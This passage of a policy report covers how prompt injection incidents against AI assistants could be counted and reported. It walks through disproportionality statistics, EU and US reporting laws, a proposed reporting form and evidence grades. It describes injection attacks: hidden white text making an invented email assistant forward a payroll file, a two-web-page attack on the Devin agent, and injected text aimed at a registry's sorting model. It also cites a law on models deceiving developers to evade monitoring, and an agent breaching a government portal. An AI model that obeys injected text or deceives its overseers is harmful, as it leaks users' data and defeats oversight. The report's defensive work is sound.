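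The number of cases and the number of campaigns measure different things. Suppose the 41 similar reports about product A had come from 41 different firms, all hit by one template. None would be a duplicate, and deleting 40 would hide 40 victims. The odds ratio for cases stays at 2.79. A has 20 campaigns, and the odds ratio for campaigns falls to 0.93 if every other injection report in the database belongs to its own campaign. Together these results suggest that A's customers were hit unusually often, but that one campaign accounts for the excess. The attacker may simply have picked A's customers, or A may be unusually weak against that template. Running the template against several products in a test environment would help distinguish these explanations.

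Published drug studies often don't specify whether they count reports or events. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* examined 22 articles on one lung condition. Ten counted reports, five counted events, the other seven did not specify, and none discussed the choice.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Disproportionality analysis is attractive because it needs no usage figures. To see why, write n for the number of sessions with product A, i for the rate of compliance with injected text per session, and p for the share of those events that somebody reports. Let o and q be the corresponding rate and share for all other failures. Then

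a/b = (n × i × p) / (n × o × q) = (i × p) / (o × q)

The number of sessions cancels out, so a product isn't penalised for being popular. The other four quantities remain, and three of them can make the comparison misleading.

The comparison depends partly on p, the share of injection events that reach the registry. Suppose two products have equal use, and each has 100 reports of other failures and 1,000 cases in which the agent followed an injected instruction. The first vendor monitors its agents closely, finds 5% of these cases and reports all 50. The second finds 1% and reports all 10. The first product's odds ratio against the second is 5 (95% interval 2.4 to 10.4), although the two are equally safe. Underreporting cancels out only if the ratio of the reporting rate for injection to the rate for other failures is the same for every product.

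The rate of other failures, o, can also make the comparison misleading. If the first vendor then halved its ordinary errors, and so halved its other reports, its odds ratio would rise to 10, a worse score, even though its product had improved.

The compliance rate i depends partly on what people use the product for. In a similar case with drugs, Liang found that reports of muscle breakdown were strongly disproportionate for levetiracetam, but doctors prescribe it for seizures, which can themselves damage muscle. An email assistant receives more injected text than a chatbot that reads only what its user types. If 1,000 of the other reports in the final comparison above came from such chatbots, removing them would lower A's odds ratio from 5.21 to 1.64, with an interval of 0.93 to 2.90. Among products that read material from strangers, A would no longer clearly stand out. The fairest comparison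 is with products that do the same job and have similar permissions.

Mixing types of evidence can distort the result more than any of this. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, prompt injection dominates the demonstrations but hardly appears among the harms in the wild, and the odds ratio between the two groups is about 205. A product that researchers like to study would therefore look far worse than one known only from customers' accidents, so demonstrations need a separate table. The harms in the wild include only two injection reports in total, so no product can reach a minimum of three, and the method can't be used on these harms alone.

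A registry can reduce the penalty for careful monitoring by recording who or what noticed each event, then repeating the analysis with only the reports from users. It should not publish a ranking of products by odds ratio. Liang warns against ranking drugs by risk in this way, and ranking AI products would also give vendors a reason to stop looking for attacks.

### Planted reports

People with something to gain can also change the counts deliberately. For example, a rival might invent injection reports about product A. In the table without duplicates, A's odds ratio is 0.93. It would take 13 false injection reports to lift the whole interval above 1, and 31 to lift the PRR to 2. New products are easier targets. For a product with ten other reports and no injection reports, five false injection reports would be enough to lift the odds ratio's whole interval above 1.

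A vendor could lower its own score by encouraging trivial complaints about its product. If product A's original 60 injection reports had all been genuine, about 150 more reports of slow responses or bad formatting would have removed the signal, because the interval would then have included 1. An attacker exploiting A might prefer to file false reports about a different product, which would mask A as B did in the example. If the registry uses a language model to sort reports, any report can also carry injected text aimed at the registry itself.

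Requiring a reachable reporter and an identified deployment makes false reports harder to file. Analysts can also repeat the test using only cases with logs or other records that an outsider can check. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports*, which applies disproportionality analysis to cosmetics, examined whether a few product names dominated each of its five main signals. A registry could similarly check whether a few reporters dominate a signal, and look closely at any signal that depends on a handful of senders or a single week. A patient rival with several real accounts could still get past these checks, which is another reason to treat a signal only as a prompt for investigation.

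### Versions that split the counts

Vendors update AI products often, so an analyst may want to test each version separately, but the counts soon become too small. If product A's 20 injection reports and 140 other reports from the final comparison are spread evenly over ten versions, each version has two injection reports and 14 others. The odds ratio for each version is still 5.21, but its interval now runs from about 1.1 to 24. No version has the three reports that most thresholds require, so analysts would not follow up any of them, even though the signal for the product as a whole is strong.

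Pooling all versions has the opposite weakness, because one bad release can go unnoticed among nine good ones. Haguinet and colleagues faced this problem with medical terms. Drug databases code "eyelid oedema" and "periorbital oedema", both swelling around the eye, as separate events. Analysing each code separately can miss a reaction reported under both, while grouping codes into broad categories dilutes it with unrelated events.

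The solution was to let each term borrow evidence from similar terms, with more weight for closer matches and less borrowing when nothing similar was available. This raised the share of label changes caught in advance from 50% to 57% and caught them five months earlier on average. It also raised the share of negatives wrongly flagged from a quarter to about a third.

Neighbouring versions of an agent could share evidence in the same way, but their similarity would be harder to measure. Medical terms have a published hierarchy, whereas a vendor may change a safeguard without announcing it, and a single line in the developer's instructions can matter more than a new model. Sharing evidence would work only if vendors disclosed what changed and when. Until they do, it's sensible to analyse the whole product first, then check whether the reports behind any signal cluster around particular dates.

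### Criticism of published studies

Researchers can download the FDA's reports and calculate an odds ratio in an afternoon. *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, a 2024 paper by Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, counts 40 published disproportionality analyses in 2017 and 180 in 2021.

Much of this work is poor. A companion paper by the same group, *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (2024), cites reviews in which over 75% of published studies left out details needed to understand and repeat the analysis, and more than two thirds overstated or misread their findings. Typical errors include treating an association as proof of cause, calculating how common a reaction is from reports alone, and advising doctors to prefer one drug over another. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*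 (2024), by four members of the group, illustrates the consequences with the unjustified alarm linking a class of diabetes drugs to pancreatitis.

A measure's name does not reliably identify its formula. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, for example, uses "ROR" for the observed count divided by the expected count, with a half added to each. On product A's original data, this formula gives 1.98, while the actual ROR is 2.79.

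The group's answer is a checklist called READUS-PV. Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators suggested items, voted on them in two rounds, and settled the wording at a final meeting, where each item needed the support of at least 80%. The result has 14 items with 32 recommendations, plus a shorter list for abstracts. Several of them address the problems in the worked example:

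- **Data:** name the database and the date of extraction, and explain how the analysts removed duplicates.
- **Counting:** specify whether the unit is a report or a pair of drug and event, and justify the comparison group.
- **Results:** give the four counts in the table, the expected number and the confidence intervals, along with every alternative analysis.
- **Cases:** describe any review of individual reports and how the reviewers judged cause.
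- **Limits:** make clear that the method alone cannot prove cause or measure how often an event occurs.

Under the checklist, researchers should also discuss unusual reporting patterns, such as solicited reports or reports from lawsuits, and declare any interest in the products. For AI agents, that would include bounty payments and a security firm's own sales.

READUS-PV governs how researchers describe a study, so a bad study can comply with every item. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* argues that the checklist's value in reducing false positives is still speculative, because its developers had not tested it on past studies. The criticism is fair, but the checklist would at least have required the analyst of product A to report the numbers that reveal B's influence.

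A checklist is not a substitute for reading the reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes the method as irreplaceable for quickly detecting rare, unpredictable reactions in which the drug plays a large part, especially when researchers also review each case carefully. For product A, that review means reading 20 reports.

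## What the law requires to be reported

A voluntary registry contains only the reports that people choose to send, which limits what even careful reading can show. A legal duty could make reporting more complete and more consistent between vendors. None of the main laws on AI incidents, cybersecurity or personal data requires a report solely because prompt injection occurred. Whether an incident must be reported depends on how much harm followed, what kind of organisation was involved and how much that organisation knows.

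### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that put such systems on the market under their own name. They must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The outer limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

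- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement of EU law that protects individuals
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authority before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This requirement would be valuable in prompt injection cases, where a vendor's own changes can make replication impossible.

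Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently has little or nothing to apply to because the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk in July 2026. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The final guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025 and was still missing when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared a year later. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance gives "unexpected behaviors" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which would fit an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in text.

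Even after 2027, most email assistants will probably not be high-risk. The high-risk list covers uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, so it would include a tool that scores job applications. But if a hidden line in a CV gets one weak candidate onto a shortlist, that is probably not a serious incident.

A separate duty has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. Updates are due every four weeks, and the final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A prompt injection that made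 a provider's agents attack its own servers might well be reportable, but the leak of one payroll file almost certainly wouldn't be.

The public may not see any of these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. The July amendments also split reports by who makes the model. A company that makes both the model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, while a company using someone else's model will report to a national authority. Reports of the same attack on two hiring tools could therefore end up in different places. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, though, so the Commission could still assemble a full set.

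### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
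4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The threshold for "catastrophic" is very high: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

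The fourth kind requires no actual harm, but it would still not cover most attacks in which an agent obeys injected text and then hides what it did. The statute concerns a model that deceives its developer and adds catastrophic risk, whereas in most of these attacks the agent misleads its user and would add no such risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If those audits cover incident records, an auditor could examine the cases a developer decided not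 to report.

All three laws were written with disasters in mind, and an ordinary prompt injection will not trigger the reporting duties in California or New York. Neither state requires developers to publish their reports, although California's office must issue an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes much closer to covering prompt injection, because a report can be due even if the harm is small. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report *actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines these as vulnerabilities that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission. The definition excludes demonstrations, such as a researcher attacking her own test account, because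 she has permission and is not malicious. It also excludes a flaw that the manufacturer finds and patches before anyone exploits it, as the guide cyberresilienceact.eu explains.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. That wording suits prompt injection because the problem has no complete fix, but an updated filter would count as a mitigating measure.

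Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security and submit a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification. The unauthorised Cline release would probably have qualified if it had happened after September 2026 and the Act covered the product. Cline would then have had to report the likely root cause to an authority, which could have asked for the agent's logs.

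A real case could still fall outside the Act. The Act covers software products and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not a service that exists only as a website, so an installed email assistant is more likely to be covered than the same assistant in a browser tab. A vendor might also argue, as with CVE numbers, that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models. That argument is weaker under the Act, which defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit.

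The larger problem is that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that companies do not have to search their older products for past exploitation, but must report any they learn about, even in products they no longer support. This could help customers who still use an old version of a coding agent. But a vendor that keeps few logs will seldom have "reliable evidence" of exploitation. And a vendor that knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting a particular vulnerability does not have to report it retrospectively, so it could treat a new injection as exploitation of the same vulnerability and not report it.

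These notifications will not provide a count of victims either, because each one covers a vulnerability, which could have one victim or ten thousand. Each notification goes to a national computer security team and normally to ENISA, and the national team passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA adds fixed vulnerabilities to a public database. It also prepares a trend report every two years, with the first due by September 2028, but the Act does not require ENISA to publish it.

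### Other security and data-breach laws

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Whether an incident is significant depends on the disruption, financial loss or damage to others, whatever the method of attack. A hospital whose assistant sent patient records to a stranger might have to report under NIS2, but a building firm of Maria's size would not. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily.

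The nearest American equivalent is CIRCIA, a 2022 law that will require organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report covered cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The details depend on a rule that the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed in April 2024 and has repeatedly delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) describes another round of public meetings in March and April 2026. In September, Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) said the final rule was still expected and could materially change who has to report.

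For a small firm, data-breach law matters most. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A vendor that handles the data on the firm's behalf must tell the firm about a breach without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring firms to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, so some small leaks would no longer be reported.

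A GDPR notice must describe the nature of the breach, the people affected, the likely consequences and the response. It doesn't have to identify prompt injection as the cause, so a regulator may file the case under "email sent to wrong recipient". Regulators also don't generally publish individual notices. Every US state has a breach law, usually limited to particular kinds of data such as social security or bank account numbers. Some states, such as California, publish notices, but California only posts those for breaches that affect more than 500 residents, which is far more people than Maria's firm employs.

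### A leaked mailbox and a blocked attempt

Two invented cases show how these laws work together. In the first, Maria's firm is in the EU and has 20 employees. Her assistant sent the payroll file to the address in the hidden paragraph, and a stranger opened it. In the second, a large provider finds that one template reached 40,000 of its users' mailboxes in a month, and that its filter stopped every attempt before the assistant acted. For the American laws, we assume the same events happened in the United States.

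| Law | Who reports | First deadline | Leaked payroll file | 40,000 blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, an email assistant is not on the list | No |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Almost certainly not, the harm is too small | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | 24 hours | Yes, if the Act covers the product and the vendor has reliable evidence | No |
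| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours | No, the firm is too small | Voluntary |
| GDPR | Organisation that controls the data | 72 hours | Yes, once the firm knows | No |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours, once the rule is final | No | Probably not |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Frontier developers | 15 days; 72 hours | No | No |

The leak should lead the firm to notify its data-protection regulator, and possibly the vendor to notify a computer security team. The regulator would know about the harm and the security team about the attack, but neither would necessarily learn that the other had a record of the same event. If Maria never opens the supplier's message in another program, there may be no notice at all.

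Nobody has to report the 40,000 attempts, although they would show more about how often attackers try than any current public source. ENISA plans to let any person or organisation report near misses voluntarily, but this part of its platform was not yet available in October 2026.

The result changes if the assistant complied but the firm's mail gateway held the file back. The firm probably has nothing to report under the GDPR, because no personal data reached a stranger. But the attacker did exploit the product, so the vendor may have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, which is the most likely of these laws to make some near misses reportable.

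### Three months to tell a government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The case shows that an organisation can go months without knowing that an AI agent has been in its systems, although this breach was not a prompt injection.

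A 72-hour limit usually starts when somebody becomes aware of the event, so it would not necessarily have prevented the delay. A company that takes 80 days to notice what its agent did and then reports within three days has met the deadline. The June and September dates alone don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI knew and how much came after. A stricter deadline would shorten only the time after OpenAI knew, and reducing the time before that would take better monitoring.

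Data-breach laws usually place the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, or on a contractor that handled it. When an outside agent takes the data, the company running that agent may be the first to know but have no duty under those laws to tell the victim. This could happen with prompt injection if an attacker steers one company's agent into another company's files.

### Compulsory, voluntary or both

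Under EU drug law, a manufacturer has 15 days to forward a report of a serious suspected reaction and 90 days for a non-serious one. This duty begins when the manufacturer receives a report that meets the minimum criteria, even if it has not concluded that its drug was responsible. Reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors in the United States, with exceptions such as certain reactions to vaccines. Some European countries require doctors to report.

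If a similar rule covered email assistants, Maria's complaint alone would start the vendor's reporting period. Under current law, a support worker can close the complaint as expected behaviour, and the vendor may never gather the evidence that would oblige it to report. The drug rule does fill databases with duplicates and weak suspicions that somebody has to sort. For prompt injection, that extra work seems worthwhile because so few real victims are on record and the vendor usually holds the log that could confirm a case.

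The general argument for mandatory reporting is that it makes the data less dependent on vendors' goodwill. If all vendors must report, an honest one does not look worse than a silent rival, and if the rules stay the same, analysts can compare two years with more confidence. The self-driving crash figures were useful for this reason. But mandatory reporting works poorly when the regulator cannot tell that an incident has happened, as when a copied file leaves only a line in the vendor's log. If the duty to report starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can even benefit from not looking. Lawyers may also trim a mandatory report to the minimum, which would remove context that an investigator needs.

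Voluntary reporting can collect information that companies would never put in a legal filing, such as near misses and embarrassing mistakes. American aviation has used it for decades, and a pilot who sends a confidential report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Volunteers are not a representative sample, though, and a vendor with a serious problem has the strongest reason not to report.

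In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed requiring organisations to report some incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and letting members of the public report directly. Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents in their 2025 proposal for the mandatory part, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

Requiring companies to report every prompt injection near miss would be a mistake. ENISA's platform launched without automatic submission, so employees must enter each notification by hand. At ten minutes each, the 40,000 blocked attempts would take about 6,700 hours to enter, or nearly four years of one person's working time, and almost every entry would be the same. A monthly total would take far less time to report and be nearly as informative.

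A mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting is still the best fit. Vendors should have to report cases in which their product followed injected text in real use and took an unauthorised action, and to forward credible complaints from users. Near misses that involve something new could be reported voluntarily, with protection for those who report them. The drawback is that the two streams would capture different shares of the real events, so their combined total would mean very little. The same case could also appear in both streams, reported once by the vendor and once by the victim.

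Some of this may not need a new law. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators could often act on what an adverse event system uncovers without new powers specific to AI. Data-protection regulators already receive notices from firms like Maria's. If they added questions to their forms about whether an AI system had sent the data and what it had read beforehand, they could start counting these cases under existing law.

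## A proposed reporting standard

Anyone collecting reports of prompt injection needs a form that separates what happened from what the reporter suspects. Existing templates were not designed for attacks and omit much of what an investigator would need. The form, evidence grades and handling rules below are a proposal that no registry has tested. Each element responds to a failure in how people report these cases now.

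### What existing templates leave out

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 reporting criteria. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The product's name and version are optional, as are the steps to reproduce the incident. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, one of them a portal for product recalls. It kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. None of the four sources deals mainly with attacks, which probably explains why the framework has no field for the attacker's text or how it reached the system.

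*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists the components that CSET, the Washington research centre, recommends for mandatory reports. The reports would distinguish incidents from near misses, state which safeguards were in place, and include system cards, model cards and datasheets as technical information. These documents describe a product in general and wouldn't show what Maria's assistant had permission to do on Monday. The paper's examples of causes include intentional abuse by a user, but in indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim.

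The template by Sidhu and colleagues is the best starting point. It links initial, follow-up and final reports under one number, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. But it also requires the reporter's full name and the model's version, and Maria may not want to give her name and probably can't find the version. The template defines an incident's end as the moment the system returns to normal functioning, which is hard to apply to an assistant that worked normally throughout while following an attacker's instructions.

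Sidhu and colleagues also describe the European Commission's draft templates. The person filing a report identifies the product by its database ID, serial or batch number and software version, then answers open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause. Such questions are easy to answer early. But the version number may not show which safeguards were running on the day of the incident, because a vendor can change those separately.

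Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws in 2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats a flaw as a condition that can lead to an incident, so a flaw report suits a researcher's demonstration better than Maria's case.

The table compares the three templates that list their fields in most detail.

| Information needed | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
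|---|---|---|---|
| Channel that carried the injected text | No field | Not listed | No field |
| Injected text | No field, though it could go in supporting material | Not listed | No field |
| User's request | No field | Purpose of the application | Actual use, optional |
| Product and version | Optional | System and model cards | Model name and version, required |
| Permissions | Level of autonomy, optional | Not listed | Autonomy and connected tools, optional |
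| Safeguards at the time | No field | Listed | Optional |
| How the event came to notice | No field | Not listed | Date of detection only |
| Reporter's role | Required | Reporter listed | Required |
| Reporter's financial interest | No field | Not listed | No field |

A prompt injection registry could add the missing fields to these templates instead of replacing them. Perset and colleagues expect other reporting systems to adjust the OECD's criteria, and a registry that keeps the common fields could still exchange records with collections that use them.

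### The form

A user like Maria can fill in all the required fields below without the vendor's help, and "unknown" is always an acceptable answer. Follow-up fields go to whoever holds the records, usually the vendor or the organisation running the agent.

| Field | Stage | What to enter | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Required | A way to reach the person, her role, and any bounty, product or lawsuit that gives her an interest | Planted reports and marketing |
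| Account | Required | What she saw, in her own words | Retellings that add certainty |
| Kind of event | Required | Attempt, compliance with harm unknown, near miss, incident or demonstration | Totals that mix demonstrations with victims |
| Product and deployment | Required | Product name and the affected installation | Downloads counted as victims |
| Dates | Required | Event and discovery, each known, estimated or unknown | Old events that look like a new wave |
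| How it came to notice | Required | Chance, alarm, audit, publicity or bounty | Careful monitoring that looks like higher risk |
| Channel | Required | Email, web page, code repository, tool description or other | Evidence from public pages applied to private mail |
| User's request | Required | The task that the user gave the system | Legitimate instructions recorded as attacks |
| Link reached | Required | Text existed, system read it, system complied, action took effect, harm followed: each confirmed, suspected, unknown or ruled out | Attempts described as leaks |
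| Evidence held | Required | The reporter's records, and who may have others | Logs that expire before anyone asks |
| Injected text | Optional | A sealed copy of each piece, or its hash and location | Pages that disappear |
| Harm | Optional | Who lost what, and how anyone knows | Incidents with no identified victim |
| Permissions | Follow-up | Accounts, files and actions open to the agent | Reports that name only the model |
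| Safeguards | Follow-up | Which were on, and which one stopped the attack | Near misses that teach nothing |
| Version and changes | Follow-up | Model, product version and recent updates | Failed repeats on a different product |
| Session log | Follow-up | Inputs, outputs and tool calls | Reliance on the agent's own account |
| Aim and outcome | Follow-up | What the text asked for and, separately, what happened | Severity ratings that measure only intent |
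| Replication | Follow-up | Number of runs and harmful runs, with and without the text | Single failures treated as refutations |
| Case and campaign numbers | Follow-up | The registry's own numbers | Duplicates and merged victims |

The form has to accept several pieces of injected text, because an attack can be split across sources and an investigator who has only one of them would miss the rest. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on the coding agent Devin that used two web pages. The first told the agent to make its files available through a local web server, and the second told it to open that server to the internet and send the attacker the address.

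Investigators also need to know whether the system treated the source as trusted. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence that restricts untrusted sources may let an email through if it comes from a coworker rather than a stranger. A user can name the sender, but the deployer has to supply the trust setting, so the report should list it with the safeguards.

A reporter who can't share the text can share a *hash* of it, a short code that software calculates from a file or passage. If two companies have the same hash, they almost certainly hold the same text, and neither has to show it to the other. But changing one character produces a completely different hash, so an attacker who greets each recipient by name could send a thousand emails with a thousand different hashes. Reporters should therefore hash the injected passage separately from the rest of the message, and investigators with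 access to the full texts should still look for near copies.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an AI security coalition, has a good list of what a session log should record: the prompt, the output, the retrieved documents, the tool calls, the model version and a session number that connects them. It also advises setting retention rules when designing the system. Ninety days would be a reasonable minimum for sessions in which an agent reads outside content and then takes an action. If most victims notice the harm weeks later, a shorter period would leave few useful logs to investigate.

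### Evidence grades

The links in the form show how far an attack got. A separate grade shows what records support the case:

| Grade | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Unverified account | A reachable reporter and an identifiable product or location |
| 2. Preserved text | An original copy of the injected text that somebody other than the reporter has examined |
| 3. Corroborated | Preserved text, plus a record of the agent's action or its effect that doesn't depend on the reporter or the agent |
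| 4. Logged | A log that shows whether the text entered the model's input and what the agent did next |
| 5. Logged and replicated | The log, plus a rebuilt case in which the action occurs significantly more often with the text than in a matched control |

An incident can get a high grade even if it caused no harm. If a log shows that Maria's assistant read the white paragraph and ignored it, the near miss gets grade 4, while an alarming leak with no records gets grade 1. The assessor should record the likely cause separately, using the WHO-UMC categories, because two people can agree on which records exist and still disagree about what they prove.

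Replication without a log isn't enough for grade 5, because the original action may have had a different cause. The theft of Cline's token would stay at grade 3 because nobody has published the log of the agent's run. A failed replication lowers a grade only if the investigator tested the same version with the same permissions and ran enough trials to rule out a substantial success rate.

These grades favour victims whose vendors keep good logs. A small firm with a careless vendor may never get beyond grade 3, however accurate its report. Analysts should therefore publish results for all grades as well as for the best-documented cases. The form should also record when a vendor had no log or refused to supply one.

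### Maria's report from start to finish

Maria sends her screenshot and her claim about the leaked salaries on Wednesday. The registry enters the case as an attempt with grade 1.

An assessor then asks for the original email as a file. Maria uploads it on Thursday, and the assessor finds the white paragraph in the message's source code, which raises the case to grade 2. Maria also finds the payroll file in her Sent folder, addressed to the outside address in that paragraph. Her mail provider's records show that the receiving server accepted the message. The case is now corroborated, at grade 3.

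The registry asks the vendor for Monday's log, which arrives the following week. The log shows the white paragraph in the model's input and, four seconds later, a command to forward the file, which is enough for grade 4. The vendor updated the assistant on Tuesday but still has Monday's version, and runs it 30 times with the paragraph and 30 times with neutral text of the same length. The assistant forwards a dummy file in 12 runs with the paragraph and in none without it. If the paragraph made no difference, all 12 would fall in that group by chance about once in 16,000 tries, so the case reaches grade 5.

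Nobody has yet shown that an outsider read the file. Two weeks later the firm receives a demand for money with a page of the payroll attached, and the registry reclassifies the case from compliance to incident. The grade stays the same, because the new evidence concerns the harm.

| Field | First report | Final record |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Office manager and user; no financial interest | Same, with her name confidential |
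| Kind of event | Attempt | Incident |
| Date of event | Monday, estimated | Monday, 09:14 UTC, known |
| How it came to notice | Chance, on copying the email into another program | Same |
| Channel | Email from a supplier | Email from the supplier's real account, which an intruder had taken over |
| User's request | Summarise the new mail | Same, confirmed by the log |
| Injected text | Screenshot | Original message, sealed, with a hash of the paragraph |
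| Links reached | Text existed: suspected; the rest unknown | All five confirmed |
| Permissions | Reads and forwards mail | Could attach any file in the mailbox without asking |
| Safeguards | Unknown | The vendor's filter missed the text, and the gateway let the file through |
| Version | Unknown | Monday's version, since replaced |
| Harm | Unknown | An outsider obtained 20 employees' salaries |
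| Evidence grade | 1 | 5 |

If the vendor had deleted the log, the case would have stopped at grade 3. The incident would still have been credible, because the address appeared only in the hidden paragraph and the demand for money showed that somebody had the file. The missing log would have mattered most to other customers, who couldn't have learned which safeguard failed.

### Periodic summaries from providers

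Even a thousand reports as good as Maria's wouldn't show how often assistants obey injected text. Drug manufacturers face the same difficulty, so they send regulators periodic safety reports as well as individual cases, with an estimate of how many patients have taken the drug. AI providers should publish a similar summary for each product every quarter. An invented example might contain these entries:

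| Item | Entry for one quarter |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 20 million sessions that read content from outside the user's organisation |
| Attempts detected | The filter flagged 200,000 passages |
| Human review | 300 of 400 randomly chosen flagged passages were real attempts |
| Test of the filter | It caught 80% of simulated attacks |
| Campaigns | 35 |
| Confirmed compliance | 12 sessions, 7 of them stopped before harm |
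| Complaints | 90, of which support staff closed 60 as expected behaviour |
| Random audit | One case of compliance in 100,000 sessions |
| Changes | New filter and new model version, with dates |

The review suggests that about 150,000 of the flagged passages were real attempts, with a 95% interval of roughly 142,000 to 158,000. If real attacks are as easy to detect as simulated ones, the filter missed a fifth of real attempts and the total was nearer 190,000. Without the review and the test, a reader would have only the count of 200,000 flagged passages, which could double when the provider installs a more sensitive filter.

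The audit found one case in 100,000 sessions, which corresponds to about 200 cases in 20 million. Because this estimate rests on a single case, it is very uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 35 to 1,100. But even 35 is almost three times the 12 cases the provider had confirmed. A provider that published only those 12 would be reporting just the cases its customers and alarms happened to catch.

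Providers may object to counting blocked attempts because most are copies of crude attacks, and a large total can frighten customers without indicating much about the danger. But near misses are plentiful and can expose a weakness before it causes harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. They also warn that a very low reporting threshold can flood a system with useless reports.

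Sampling reduces the review work, but it can miss new attacks. Suppose 50 of the 200,000 flagged passages belong to a new attack. A random sample of 400 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Providers should therefore publish the automatic total, review a random sample to correct it, and examine the first example of every new template. They would send individual near-miss reports only for new templates.

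A provider could still choose a definition of exposure or a sample that makes its results look better. An outside auditor should therefore draw the samples and check the definitions. When a definition changes, the summary should also recalculate the previous quarter's figures under the new one.

### Public or confidential intake

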